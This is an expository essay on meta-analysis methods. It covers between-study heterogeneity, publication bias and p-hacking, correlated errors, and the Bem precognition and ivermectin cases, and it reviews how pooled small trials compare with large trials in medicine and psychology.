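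Results vary much more across ordinary collections of studies than across close replications, because the studies' designs differ. Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, found an average tau of 0.33 in 150 meta-analyses from cognitive, organizational and social psychology, compared with 0.09 in 57 close replications. The ordinary meta-analyses had larger effects, but adjusting for this lowered their tau only to 0.27. The 58 meta-analyses with the narrowest inclusion criteria still averaged 0.29. Grouping studies by the factors the meta-analysts thought important left most of the variation unexplained.

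Holzmeister and colleagues separated some of the possible causes of variation between results. When the same experiment ran in different populations, the median tau was 0.06. When researchers tested one hypothesis with several designs on people from the same population, it was 0.23, though from only 11 estimates in two papers. Results also varied widely when different analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data. A strong study can't reduce that variation by enrolling more people. Preregistration prevents researchers from picking a favourable analysis, but the study still has only one analysis.

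The low figure for populations may not apply widely. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua reply in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any such estimate depends on which populations researchers sampled. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that the replications relied mostly on university students in Western countries. The three surveys also draw on many of the same replication projects, so their agreement that tau is low in close replications is not independent confirmation.

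The table applies these values to the six-study example, with the studies' sizes unchanged.

| Source of tau | Tau | Shared bias below which the five weak studies win |
|---|---|---|
| Same experiment, different populations (Holzmeister and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Close replications (Linden and Hönekopp) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Six-study example | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Same hypothesis, different designs (Holzmeister and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.20 |
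| Ordinary psychology meta-analyses (Linden and Hönekopp) | 0.33 | 0.29 |

A pool of weak studies can beat one strong study despite a large shared bias if the studies differ as much as ordinary psychology studies do. But when the studies are near copies of one another, even a slight shared bias makes the strong study better.

In psychology, plausible numbers can favour either the pool or the strong study, and I squared from the published studies can't be used to decide between them. The average effect in Linden and Hönekopp's 150 meta-analyses was 0.47, and Holzmeister and colleagues note that replications in psychology and economics tend to find effects about half as large as the published ones. Together these suggest a shared bias of very roughly 0.23, which would favour the pool because it is below the 0.29 in the last row. But the tau of 0.33 comes from published studies, and part of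 it may be variation in bias instead of variation in true effects. That part would not make the strong study's setting any less typical. If the true effects varied with a tau of only 0.23, the strong study's typical error would be 0.24 and the weak pool's would be about 0.29.

A high tau makes it easier for a pool of weak studies to beat one strong study, but it also makes the average less useful for any particular decision. With a tau of 0.33 and an average effect of 0.47, the effect in a given setting could easily be negligible or twice the average.

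### One large new trial or many small ones

The same arithmetic applies to future studies. In *Planning future studies based on the conditional power of a meta-analysis*, Roloff, Higgins and Sutton (2012) calculate the conditional power of an inconclusive meta-analysis, which is the chance that it will become statistically significant after new trials, given the results so far and an assumed true average effect.

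One example is the use of antibiotics to prevent infection after ear surgery. Six trials with 1,291 participants gave an inconclusive pooled result and showed no sign of heterogeneity. Adding 1,810 patients would give the updated meta-analysis 90 percent power to detect a worthwhile benefit, whether they came from one trial or ten. A new trial analyzed without the existing evidence would need 2,610 patients for the same power.

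The result was very different for sublingual immunotherapy, an allergy treatment that places small amounts of an allergen under the tongue. Six trials had tested it in 229 patients allergic to house dust mites. Their symptoms improved by 0.58 standard deviations on average, but the interval ran from an improvement of 1.43 to a worsening of 0.27. I squared was 88 percent. The width of the interval implies a tau of about 1, twice the improvement of 0.5 that Roloff and colleagues wanted to be able to detect.

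If the new trials varied as much as the old ones, no single trial could bring the conditional power to 90 percent, however many patients it enrolled, because it would add only one more setting. Dividing the same number of patients among ten trials would raise the power only to about 60 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 35 new trials with 1,250 patients in total, or about 36 patients each. Even if the variance between the new trials were 30 percent lower, it would take 25 trials.

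Roloff and colleagues suggest that reviewers in this position should recommend against further studies of the same question. That seems right, since a health service is unlikely to organise 35 trials just to estimate an average. It would learn more by studying why some patients improved so much, perhaps comparing doses or age groups within a few larger trials.

The calculation also assumes that the new trials are unbiased. Thirty-five trials of 36 patients each could easily share a flaw, such as patients guessing which treatment they had received. If the flaw biased results towards benefit, a significant result would be more likely whether or not the treatment worked. *Obtaining evidence by a single well-powered trial or several modestly powered trials* also favoured a series of small trials when effects vary, but the advantage depends on running the small trials as carefully as the large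 one.

Splitting one trial into several on paper doesn't add the evidence that running it in more places would. In an example about chemotherapy before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, Roloff and colleagues found that adding one trial with 2,000 deaths gave a conditional power of 55 percent. Arbitrarily dividing that trial into four identical parts of 500 deaths raised the power to 95 percent without adding any patients or settings. The four parts agreed with one another because they came from the same trial, and this agreement lowered the estimate of tau and made the pooled result seem more certain than was justified.

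## Why weak studies can err in the same direction

Researchers usually hope to find an effect, journals prefer to publish studies that find one, and people who study the same question often borrow each other's methods. The errors of weak studies therefore tend to point the same way, usually towards a larger effect. Because these errors tend not to cancel out as chance errors do, the shared bias b is unlikely to be close to zero.

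### Publishing only significant results

Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.10 and researchers test it in studies with a standard error of 0.20. A positive result is statistically significant only if the estimate exceeds 1.96 × 0.20, or about 0.39. Chance has to add at least 0.29 to the true effect, which happens about 7 percent of the time. If journals publish only those studies, the average published result is the mean of the part of the bell curve above the cutoff:

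average = μ + SE × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), where c = 1.96 − μ/SE

Here μ is the true effect, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c. In this case c is 1.46 and the average is 0.10 + 0.20 × 1.90 = 0.48, nearly five times the true effect.

A study with a standard error of 0.08 needs an estimate of only 0.16 to reach significance, and its significant results average 0.20. So a strong study is inflated too if it was published because of its result, though by 0.10 instead of 0.38. (The strong study in the six-study example is not significant, so this kind of selection can't have inflated it.)

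| True effect | Chance of a significant positive result, SE 0.20 | Average of those results | Chance of a significant positive result, SE 0.08 | Average of those results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 | 2.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.48 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 32% | 0.52 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.60 | over 99% | 0.50 |

With a standard error of 0.20, the significant results average 0.47 when the treatment does nothing and 0.52 when its effect is 0.30. Someone who averages only these results learns very little about the size of the effect.

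### When a replication makes the estimate worse

Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2015) showed mathematically in *The replication paradox* that adding published replications does not generally reduce bias, because journals select replications by their results, as they do original studies. People usually assume that a second study can only help. In a blog post about the work, also titled *The Replication Paradox*, Nuijten describes asking psychology students, social scientists and quantitative psychologists about pairs of published studies that differed only in size. In almost every case, nearly all of them said that combining the two would give the most accurate estimate.

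The table shows how pooling can make an estimate worse. If the true effect is 0.10 and journals publish only significant positive results, the published estimate from a large original study with a standard error of 0.08 will average 0.20. For a small replication with a standard error of 0.20, the average will be 0.48. Combining these in a common-effect model gives 0.24, which is further from the true effect than the original study's estimate. The confidence interval also gets narrower, so the pooled estimate looks more certain.

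If the journal had agreed to publish the replication whatever it found, the replication's result would average 0.10 and the combined estimate would fall to 0.19. The small study would then help a little despite being just as imprecise, so the harm here comes from selective publication rather than the study's size.

Nuijten recommends either eliminating publication bias, for example by having journals accept studies before the results are known, or using only studies with high statistical power. The first is better when possible, because judging a study's power requires knowing roughly how large the true effect is.

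### Choosing what to report

Selecting whole studies for publication wastes a lot of research. If the true effect is 0.10, researchers would have to run about 69 studies with a standard error of 0.20 to get five significant positive results, and leave the other 64 unpublished. Selection in the six-study example can't have been that strict, since two of the five weak results are not significant. But researchers can also select within a study, by p-hacking or leaving out disappointing outcomes, which inflates the results without leaving any study unpublished.

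*Meta-analyzing the multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which 50 to 60 percent of psychologists admitted not reporting some of the outcomes they had measured. It also cites a check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, whose published reports omitted 42 percent of the planned outcomes.

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues used ten multi-laboratory replication projects in psychology, with 211 samples and 14 outcomes, to find out how much damage a free choice of analysis could do. The laboratories had registered their analyses in advance, which largely protected the real results. The researchers worked out what each laboratory could have reported if it had been free to choose, by varying ordinary decisions about processing the data, such as which ages to include, what counts as an outlier and how to combine several questions into one score.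 These choices typically gave a laboratory thousands of possible results.

If every laboratory had reported the result with the smallest p-value in the predicted direction, the pooled standardized mean differences would have risen by between 0.10 and 0.48. The largest increase was in an experiment on whether people give more money to a common pool when they have to decide quickly. The pooled effect there rose from an average of −0.03 with analyses chosen at random to 0.45 (interval 0.34 to 0.56) with the most favourable ones. Pooled estimates across the projects were similar when each laboratory tried only 100 random analyses and kept the best.

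The 0.45 figure may overstate the effect arbitrary choices alone can have. The most influential decision in that experiment was whether to exclude people who ignored the time limit, and excluding them can change what kind of people are in each group.

More reassuringly, in 205 of the 294 studies (counting each outcome separately), none of the possible analyses gave a significant result in the predicted direction, so these choices often could not turn a null result into a significant one. But a pool can be biased even if most of its studies are not significant, because a small shift in the same direction in each study is enough. When the choices were random instead of selected, they mostly cancelled out, and the pooled estimates varied by no more than 0.04 standard deviations.

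Larger samples offered little protection, because the spread of possible results within a laboratory was almost unrelated to its sample size. But most of the laboratories tested fewer than about 200 people, so this may not apply to a trial with thousands. Statistical corrections for publication selection did not remove the inflation either.

### Ten studies that count as two

Studies can share a bias even if researchers report all their results. In a drug trial with poor controls, doctors may know which treatment the next patient will receive and steer the sickest patients away from the new drug. Ten trials with this weakness are likely to err in the same direction. This can also happen when ten teams use the same faulty questionnaire or computer program.

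If the errors of k equally precise studies have a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent studies:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the errors of ten studies have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the studies count as about 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5). Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. Even with a correlation of 0.1, ten studies count as about five independent ones, and the limit is ten.

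A correlation of 0.5 is not especially extreme. It arises when each study has a standard error of 0.20 and the analyst's uncertainty about their shared bias has the same standard deviation. The average of ten such studies has a typical error of 0.21. Quadrupling the number of participants in every study would cut each standard error to 0.10 but would not reduce the uncertainty about the shared bias. The correlation would rise to 0.8, and the typical error of the average would fall only to 0.20.

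A shared bias moves every estimate by the same amount, so it does not show up in Q or tau, which measure how much the estimates differ. An analyst has to estimate ρ, the correlation between the studies' errors, from how the studies were done, for instance by checking whether they used the same equipment or whether their researchers had the same reasons to favour one answer.

### Ninety experiments on seeing the future

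Parapsychology is a useful test of how much bias a literature can contain, because most scientists think the effects it studies do not exist. If they are right, any positive average must come from error. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show that future events influence people. In one, participants chose between two curtains on a screen before the computer decided at random which curtain hid an erotic picture. They chose correctly 53.1 percent of the time.

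*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, with 12,406 participants. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.11. If there were no real effect and chance were the only source of error, a result this strong would occur about once in eight billion attempts.

Bem and colleagues had reasonable answers to the charge of publication bias. They had asked researchers for unpublished replications, and the 34 replications that had not been peer reviewed showed the same average effect, 0.06, as the 35 that had. Small studies did not report clearly larger effects than big ones. They also calculated that it would take 544 missing experiments with almost no effect to reduce the overall average to 0.01.

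That last figure counts only missing experiments. Selective analysis of the existing ones could produce the average even if none were missing. A bias of 0.09 would account for the entire effect, and in the 211-sample study even the smallest increase from worst-case selection was about that size. The corrections that Bem and colleagues tried gave different estimates. The estimate was 0.01 with PET, between 0.05 and 0.08 with three other methods, and 0.20 with p-curve analysis, which uses only the significant results.

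Many of the experiments also used the same software, which Bem gave to other researchers. An experiment counted as an exact replication only if it used that software. Suppose people choose the right-hand curtain 55 percent of the time and a faulty program puts the picture there 55 percent of the time. They would be correct in 50.5 percent of trials without any knowledge of the future, and every laboratory using the program would find the same thing. This example is hypothetical and doesn't describe a known fault in Bem's software. The 31 exact replications had an average effect of 0.08 and the 38 modified ones 0.05, a difference small enough to be chance, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the whole literature.

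The Transparent Psi Project repeated the curtain experiment, which had the largest average effect of the types of experiment Bem and colleagues pooled, 0.14 across 14 experiments. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, asked 29 experts to agree on the design beforehand. Fifteen of them believed the original results showed extrasensory perception and 14 did not, and Bem took part. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and their software sent each result to a public database as it came in.

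Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, more than twice as many as the 14 earlier experiments combined. The participants chose correctly in 49.89 percent of 37,836 trials. Kekecs and colleagues estimated that the true rate was between 49.11 and 50.67 percent, using a 99.75 percent interval. With 18 trials per person, the average effect of 0.14 in the earlier experiments would correspond to a rate between 51 and 52 percent, above that range.

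The project could easily have missed a rate of 50.2 percent, and it tested only one of Bem's methods. It also used different erotic pictures. Bem and colleagues had blamed an earlier failed replication partly on less explicit pictures, but this time the panel had approved the change before anyone saw the results. A later audit found several departures from the plan, including overwritten server access logs and a computing auditor with ties to one of the laboratories. Kekecs and colleagues wrote in an August 2023 correction that these problems were unlikely to have affected a null result but could have cast doubt on a positive one.

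If precognition does not exist, dozens of laboratories found a consistent effect that isn't real. The psychologists Etienne LeBel and Kurt Peters had already pointed out that Bem's 2011 paper met the normal standards of the field. Psychologists therefore had to reconsider either their beliefs about time and causality or their trust in ordinary research methods. It is much easier to accept that the methods are less reliable than they seemed, which means that agreement among many ordinary studies is weaker evidence than it looks, in other subjects too.

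### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Medical trials can share biases too, and a few may be fraudulent. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several small trials suggested that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, helped patients recover. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022) describes 29 studies whose pooled risk ratio was 0.33, which would mean the drug prevented two-thirds of bad outcomes.

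One of the most favourable trials came from a team in Egypt led by Ahmed Elgazzar. When outsiders obtained the raw data, they found that some patients appeared to have died before the trial began, and that others were listed in groups of four that looked like copies of the same four people. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* concludes that either the trial never happened or someone had heavily edited the data.

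The problem came to light shortly after the infectious disease researcher Andrew Hill and colleagues published a favourable meta-analysis. Hill promptly offered to retract it and write a new analysis of what had gone wrong, according to a post on an NEJM blog (2022). The new analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), sorted the trials by quality. The potentially fraudulent study had a risk ratio for death of 0.08 (interval 0.02 to 0.35), while the trials with a low risk of bias had a ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.56 to 1.66).

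A single extreme result can shift a pooled estimate a long way. If an analyst combined just these two estimates in a common-effect model, the suspect study would get only 13 percent of the weight, yet the risk ratio would fall from 0.96, almost no benefit, to 0.70, a 30 percent reduction in deaths. Giving the suspect study half its normal weight would still leave the ratio at about 0.82. Discounting works for a study that might be somewhat biased, but a study with invented data should get no weight.

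The same trials also appeared in many reviews. The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz told ScienceAlert that dozens of meta-analyses had included potentially or definitely fraudulent ivermectin studies. A reader who found ten favourable meta-analyses might have taken them as ten independent confirmations, even though they partly repeated the same error.

Larger trials of ivermectin found much less benefit. The TOGETHER trial in Brazil compared ivermectin with a placebo in 1,358 outpatients. It found that 14.7 percent of those given ivermectin went to hospital or needed long observation in an emergency department, compared with 16.3 percent of those given the placebo. The difference could have been due to chance. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 randomized trials with 23,243 participants. The risk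 ratio for death was 0.94 in hospital patients (interval 0.74 to 1.20) and 0.88 in outpatients (interval 0.55 to 1.42).

Eight of the 40 trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because of poor randomization, failure to conceal which treatment came next, or incomplete blinding. Leaving them out gave a risk ratio for death of 0.93. By then the pool contained enough good evidence that the weak trials hardly affected the result, unlike in 2021.

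Bias may not explain all of the early results. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* grouped 12 trials by how common the parasitic worm infection strongyloidiasis was in the region. The risk ratio for death was 0.25 where the infection was common and 0.84 elsewhere. Doctors often give steroids to patients with severe COVID-19, and steroids can make this infection deadly, so ivermectin may have saved some patients by killing the worms. The explanation is plausible, but only four trials took place where the infection was common, and the confidence interval for their combined result ran from 0.09 to 0.70. Those trials may also have differed from the others in quality.

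Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues responded to the ivermectin case by urging meta-analysts to request and check every patient's data instead of relying on published summaries. They acknowledged that this would overturn decades of practice. A reply in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defended the usual approach. Collecting patient records from dozens of teams is slow, and some honest teams may be unable to share them. But in the Elgazzar case, the evidence of copied patients was in the individual records, so no formula for weighting the published risk ratios could have revealed it.

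## What happened when large studies tested earlier pools

Large trials overturned the early ivermectin results, as they had the magnesium results in the 1990s, but a few reversals can't show how often pooled results are misleading. To find out, several groups of researchers collected every case they could find of a large study and a set of smaller ones addressing the same question, and checked how well the results agreed. Their conclusions range from good agreement to very poor agreement, partly because they define agreement differently.

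### Two verdicts within a year

In *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, Cappelleri, Ioannidis and colleagues (1996) compared large trials with smaller ones in the same meta-analysis. They used 79 existing meta-analyses in which a trial had at least 1,000 patients, and 61 in which a trial had enough statistical power. They counted a disagreement when the two results differed by more than chance would explain. With random-effects calculations, large and small trials agreed in 90 percent of the first set and 82 percent of the second. If both always estimated the same effect without bias, about 95 percent would agree.

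Cappelleri and colleagues found a plausible explanation for ten of the 15 disagreements. In five, the control patients in the large and small trials had different risks. In four, the trials differed in protocol or in other specific ways, and in one there may have been publication bias. These explanations call for caution because they came after the results were known, and the timing argument for magnesium was also plausible.

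This definition of agreement favors small trials, because an imprecise pooled estimate can be far from the large trial's result without differing significantly from it. For example, *Comparison of Large Versus Smaller Randomized Trials for Mental Health-Related Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Gilbody and colleagues, 2005) counted two results as compatible even though three small trials of praying for sick people had a pooled odds ratio of 0.31 for bad outcomes and a trial with 1,013 participants had one of 0.96. The random-effects model makes agreement even more likely, because it widens the intervals when trial results vary. Cappelleri and colleagues found twice as many disagreements when they used the common-effect model.

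LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues (1997), in *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*, were much more critical of pooling. They began with 12 large trials from four leading medical journals and looked for earlier meta-analyses of the same treatments. They found 19, which shared 40 outcomes with the trials. A result was positive if it showed a statistically significant benefit and negative otherwise, and a pool agreed with a trial if both were positive or both were negative. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

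| | Large trial positive | Large trial negative |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pool positive | 13 | 6 |
| Earlier pool negative | 7 | 14 |

If the large trials were correct, a doctor who followed the pools would have adopted an ineffective treatment in 6 of 19 cases and rejected a useful one in 7 of 21. LeLorier and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The verdicts agreed in 67.5 percent of cases, and the agreement expected by chance was 50 percent, so kappa was (0.675 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.35.

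Comparing significance is a bad way to judge agreement. If two unbiased studies of the same real effect each have 80 percent power, they will agree on significance only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In LeLorier and colleagues' data, the pool and the trial pointed in the same direction for 32 of the 40 outcomes. Their estimates differed significantly for only five, where chance would give about two. In more than half of the disagreements, the pool had missed a benefit that the large trial found, so inflated pools can't explain all of them. LeLorier and colleagues acknowledged that their measure overstates the statistical discrepancy, but they used it because doctors have to decide whether to give a treatment.

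The results also depended on which trials researchers chose. Ioannidis, Cappelleri and Lau (1998), in *Issues in comparisons between meta-analyses and large trials*, found more discrepancies when researchers took large trials from influential journals, which may prefer trials that contradict earlier evidence. Existing meta-analyses may favour trials that resemble one another. Counting secondary outcomes also produced more discrepancies. Agreement, measured by kappa, varied from 0.22 to 0.72 depending on how it was defined. When the comparison took account of both the size of the effects and their uncertainty, large trials disagreed with meta-analyses 10 to 23 percent of the time. That range, two to five times what chance would produce, is more useful than either of the original verdicts.

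### The most precise trial in 200 reviews

A doctor without a meta-analysis might look for the best trial instead. Glasziou, Shepperd and Brassey (2010), in *Can we rely on the best trial?*, tested this approach on a random sample of 200 Cochrane reviews. They compared the most precise trial in each review with the review's overall result, this time using the pool as the standard. The two agreed on statistical significance 81 percent of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.90.

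Both figures overstate how well the single trial matches the pool. The 81 percent includes reviews with only one trial, where the trial and the pool were the same and had to agree. Among the 132 reviews that pooled at least two trials, the two results disagreed in 36, so the agreement was 73 percent. The correlation is high partly because the most precise trial had about half the weight in the pool it was compared with. Even two unrelated, equally variable numbers each have a correlation of 0.71 with their average.

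In these 132 reviews, the pooled result and the most precise trial disagreed mostly in one direction. When the trial was significant, the pooled result was too in 41 of 46 cases. When the trial was not significant, the pooled result still was in 31 of 86. Most of those 31 trials were too small to settle the matter, and in 25 of them the confidence interval included the pooled estimate. The median size of the most precise trial was only 183 participants, so even the best study in a typical review was weak.

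All five cases in which only the trial was significant had substantial heterogeneity. In a review of the antibiotic azithromycin for chest infections, the most precise trial suggested that the drug nearly halved treatment failures, while all 14 trials together showed almost no difference. Glasziou and colleagues conclude that relying on the most precise trial is reasonable if no meta-analysis exists and the trial has enough power. Power matters because a small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that a treatment doesn't work. Relying on one trial also saves a lot of time, since a full review takes around 1,100 hours and a search for the best trial takes a few.

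### Trials with more than 10,000 people

In the early comparisons a trial needed only about 1,000 patients to count as large. Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, set the threshold at 10,000. They found 82 such trials in published meta-analyses, 64 of them on heart and circulatory disease, and pooled the very large and the smaller trials separately. They then calculated a ratio of odds ratios for each question:

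ratio = odds ratio in the very large trials / odds ratio in the smaller trials

An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment, so if the very large trials' odds ratio divided by the smaller trials' is above 1, the smaller trials made the treatment look better.

The average ratio for the trials' main outcomes was 1.00, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.04, and the average for deaths from any cause was also 1.00. Three of the 61 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. In two of those three, the very large trials had the more favourable results.

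The meta-analyses behind the overall ratio of 1.00 included small trials from before and after the very large trial in roughly equal numbers, but an analyst who has to decide before a large trial exists has only the earlier ones. When Kastrati and colleagues kept only small trials published up to the year of the very large trial, the ratio for main outcomes rose to 1.05 (interval 1.01 to 1.10). Later small trials were less favourable than early ones, with a ratio of 1.10 (interval 1.04 to 1.18). The very large trials' results were therefore about midway between those of the early and late small trials, so the overall ratio could be 1.00 even though the early trials were too optimistic.

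A 5 percent difference matters more when the effect is small. If early trials give an odds ratio of 0.70, a very large trial would on average find about 0.74, still a substantial benefit. But an early estimate of 0.90 would become about 0.95, and nearly half the apparent benefit would be gone. Modest effects are common in very large trials. Kastrati and colleagues examined 120 of them, including some they could not compare with smaller trials, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

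The agreement may not extend to pools of truly small trials. Some of the "smaller" trials had more than 9,000 participants, and Kastrati and colleagues think this partly explains why the results matched so well. Small trials run after a famous trial also aren't fully independent evidence, because researchers who know its result may design, analyse or publish their own work differently.

### Small trials in the pandemic

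COVID-19 was a harsher test because researchers had to work quickly and many trials were tiny. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, sorted 221 trials from 25 meta-analyses into large and small. The median small trial had 126 participants. They divided the small trials' result by the large trials' result, the reverse of the ratio above. Inverted to match, their ratio is 1.18 (interval 1.05 to 1.32), or 1.23 (interval 1.05 to 1.47) for small trials published up to the year of the first large trial.

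The small trials were roughly right about some treatments. They suggested that steroids reduced deaths by 9 percent and that the arthritis drug tocilizumab reduced them by 13 percent, and the large trials found reductions of 11 and 12 percent. The small trials were misleading mostly about treatments that turned out to do little. In 29 small trials, blood plasma from recovered patients appeared to cut deaths by 22 percent, but nine large trials found a reduction of only 1 percent. The results for the gout drug colchicine followed almost the same pattern. For anakinra, another arthritis drug, the large trial's result was much more favourable than that of the small trials.

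The average gap is probably smaller than the headline figure, because one of the 25 comparisons seems to contain an error. It lists 70 people with symptoms among 842 given protective antibodies and 13 among 841 controls. This would mean the antibodies made illness five times as common, so someone has probably swapped the two groups. Without that comparison, the published figures give a ratio of about 1.12, with an interval of 1.05 to 1.19. Some antibody trials also count more than once, because Kim and colleagues include results for all patients and for subgroups of the same patients. Even so, small trials were too favourable on average, and by more than in Kastrati and colleagues' collection.

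### Fifteen effects in psychology

Psychologists can check pooled estimates against multi-laboratory replications, which publication selection can't distort. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared the two for 15 effects. The estimates differed significantly for 12 of them, and the meta-analytic effects were on average almost three times as large as the replication effects.

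Kvarven and colleagues also tried three corrections for publication bias (trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model) and concluded that none substantively improved the estimates. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* cites the same work as evidence that corrections help, because they reduced the overestimation. Both descriptions can be true, since a correction can reduce an overestimate and still leave it much too high.

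A ratio of three suggests that readers should divide any pooled effect in psychology by three, but that isn't what the data show. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the 15 pairs and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of estimates (interval 0.32 to 0.90). Larger pooled effects generally went with larger replicated effects, so the pools did contain information. The best-fitting line was:

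replication effect = −0.18 + 0.80 × pooled effect

On this line, a pooled effect of 0.40 corresponds to a replication effect of 0.14, about a third as large, while a pooled effect of 0.80 corresponds to 0.46, more than half as large. Small pooled effects therefore deserve the most suspicion, since those below about 0.23 correspond to a replication effect of zero or less.

A later case fits the line closely. Babies tend to listen longer to the high-pitched, sing-song speech that adults use with them than to ordinary adult speech. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis of 34 studies put this preference at 0.67 standard deviations. The line predicts 0.36 for a replication. When 67 laboratories tested 2,329 infants, they found 0.35. One accurate prediction from a line fitted to 15 points may be luck, but dividing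 the meta-analysis's estimate by three would have given 0.22, which is below the replication's interval of 0.29 to 0.42.

### Whether publication bias can explain the gap

Lewis and colleagues then asked whether publication bias could account for the whole difference. They assumed the worst about how strongly journals had favoured significant results, rather than estimating it, so they discarded every significant result in the expected direction and pooled the rest. If journals select only by significance and direction, the remaining studies should be a fair sample of all results that were nonsignificant or in the opposite direction, published or not. The method is deliberately pessimistic. If the true effect is 0.10 and studies have a standard error of 0.20, for example, the remaining results will average only about 0.07.

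They could do this for 13 of the effects. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but for 8 of the 13, even the worst-case estimate was larger than the replication result. The worst-case estimate stayed above zero for all but one effect.

This is strong evidence that publication bias, at least in its simplest form, is not the only cause. The original studies could still be biased in other ways. If researchers choose favourable outcomes or exclusions, they can raise a result from 0.05 to 0.20 without making it significant, and the worst-case pool will include the inflated figure. A fault shared by the experiments would also affect that pool. And the 62 percent figure comes from comparing estimates without allowing for how imprecise many of them are.

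Lewis and colleagues favour explanations that allow both estimates to be right. One of the 15 effects is that people become more willing to meet members of another group after imagining a friendly conversation with one of them. Researchers in the meta-analysed studies had picked a group that suited the local setting, but 34 of the 35 laboratories in the replication asked participants to imagine talking to a Muslim. The laboratories were in nine countries, where prejudice against Muslims probably varied. Researchers whose own finding is at stake may also take more care over an experiment than a team following somebody else's instructions.

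These explanations are plausible, but they have to account for a gap that is nearly always in the same direction. The results of close replications also varied little between populations, which is evidence against a large role for local culture. The choice of design is a more plausible explanation, since results varied more when researchers tested one hypothesis in several ways. Researchers could settle the matter with a replication that randomly assigns laboratories to use either the standard materials or materials adapted to their setting.

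It may also be possible to correct pools more successfully than Kvarven and colleagues did. Li and colleagues estimate the strength of publication selection from many other meta-analyses instead of from the few studies in one pool. In simulations and in two infant replications, this generally improved the forecasts, although the prediction intervals still missed too many results. The evidence on selection in infant research comes from only five meta-analyses, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

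### Why psychology looks worse than medicine

The gaps have to be on one scale before the fields can be compared. Multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by about 0.55 gives an approximate standardized mean difference. The table shows the medical results after this conversion.

| Comparison | Approximate average overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Smaller trials before trials of over 10,000 people (Kastrati and colleagues) | 0.03 |
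| Small COVID-19 trials (Kim and colleagues) | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Fifteen psychology effects (Kvarven and colleagues) | 0.25 |

The overstatement corresponds to the shared bias b in the six-study example. With a bias of 0.03, the five weak studies would estimate the average effect better than the strong one if tau were above about 0.05. With a bias of 0.25, tau would have to be above about 0.28. So pooling is much easier to defend in a literature like heart medicine's than in one like these parts of psychology.

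Part of the difference comes from which cases researchers compared. The "small" medical trials in Kastrati and colleagues' collection were often larger than a whole multi-laboratory project in psychology. Replicators also tend to choose well-known or disputed findings, which may be more inflated than ordinary ones. A very large medical trial usually tests a treatment that experts are unsure about but that looked promising enough in a series of smaller trials to justify the expense.

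Research practices also differ between psychology and medicine. In *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, Van Aert and colleagues (2019) compared psychology with medicine because medicine had paid more attention to publication bias and to registering studies. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its main outcome. Medical trials also often count deaths or heart attacks, which give researchers less room to make favourable choices than a score built from several questions does.

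Mental health trials have features of both fields. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that large and small trials disagreed beyond chance in four of 16 meta-analyses, or four of nine when those on giving up smoking were excluded. In three of the four, the small trials had the larger effects. Nine small trials suggested that the antipsychotic risperidone halved treatment failures compared with older drugs, but a large trial with almost as many patients as the nine together found no difference. An updated review later included previously unpublished small trials with negative results. The rate of disagreement is imprecise because there were so few meta-analyses, but the risperidone case is fairly direct evidence of missing results in a field that relies heavily on rating scales.

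### Large studies against each other

All but one of these comparisons treat the large study as correct. Furukawa, Streiner and Hori (2000), in *Discrepancies among megatrials*, tested that assumption by comparing large trials with one another. They found 289 pairs of trials, with more than 1,000 participants in each trial, that tested the same treatment for the same outcome in the same kind of patients. The two estimates were statistically compatible in 73 percent of pairs, and the kappa for agreement between the conclusions was 0.40.

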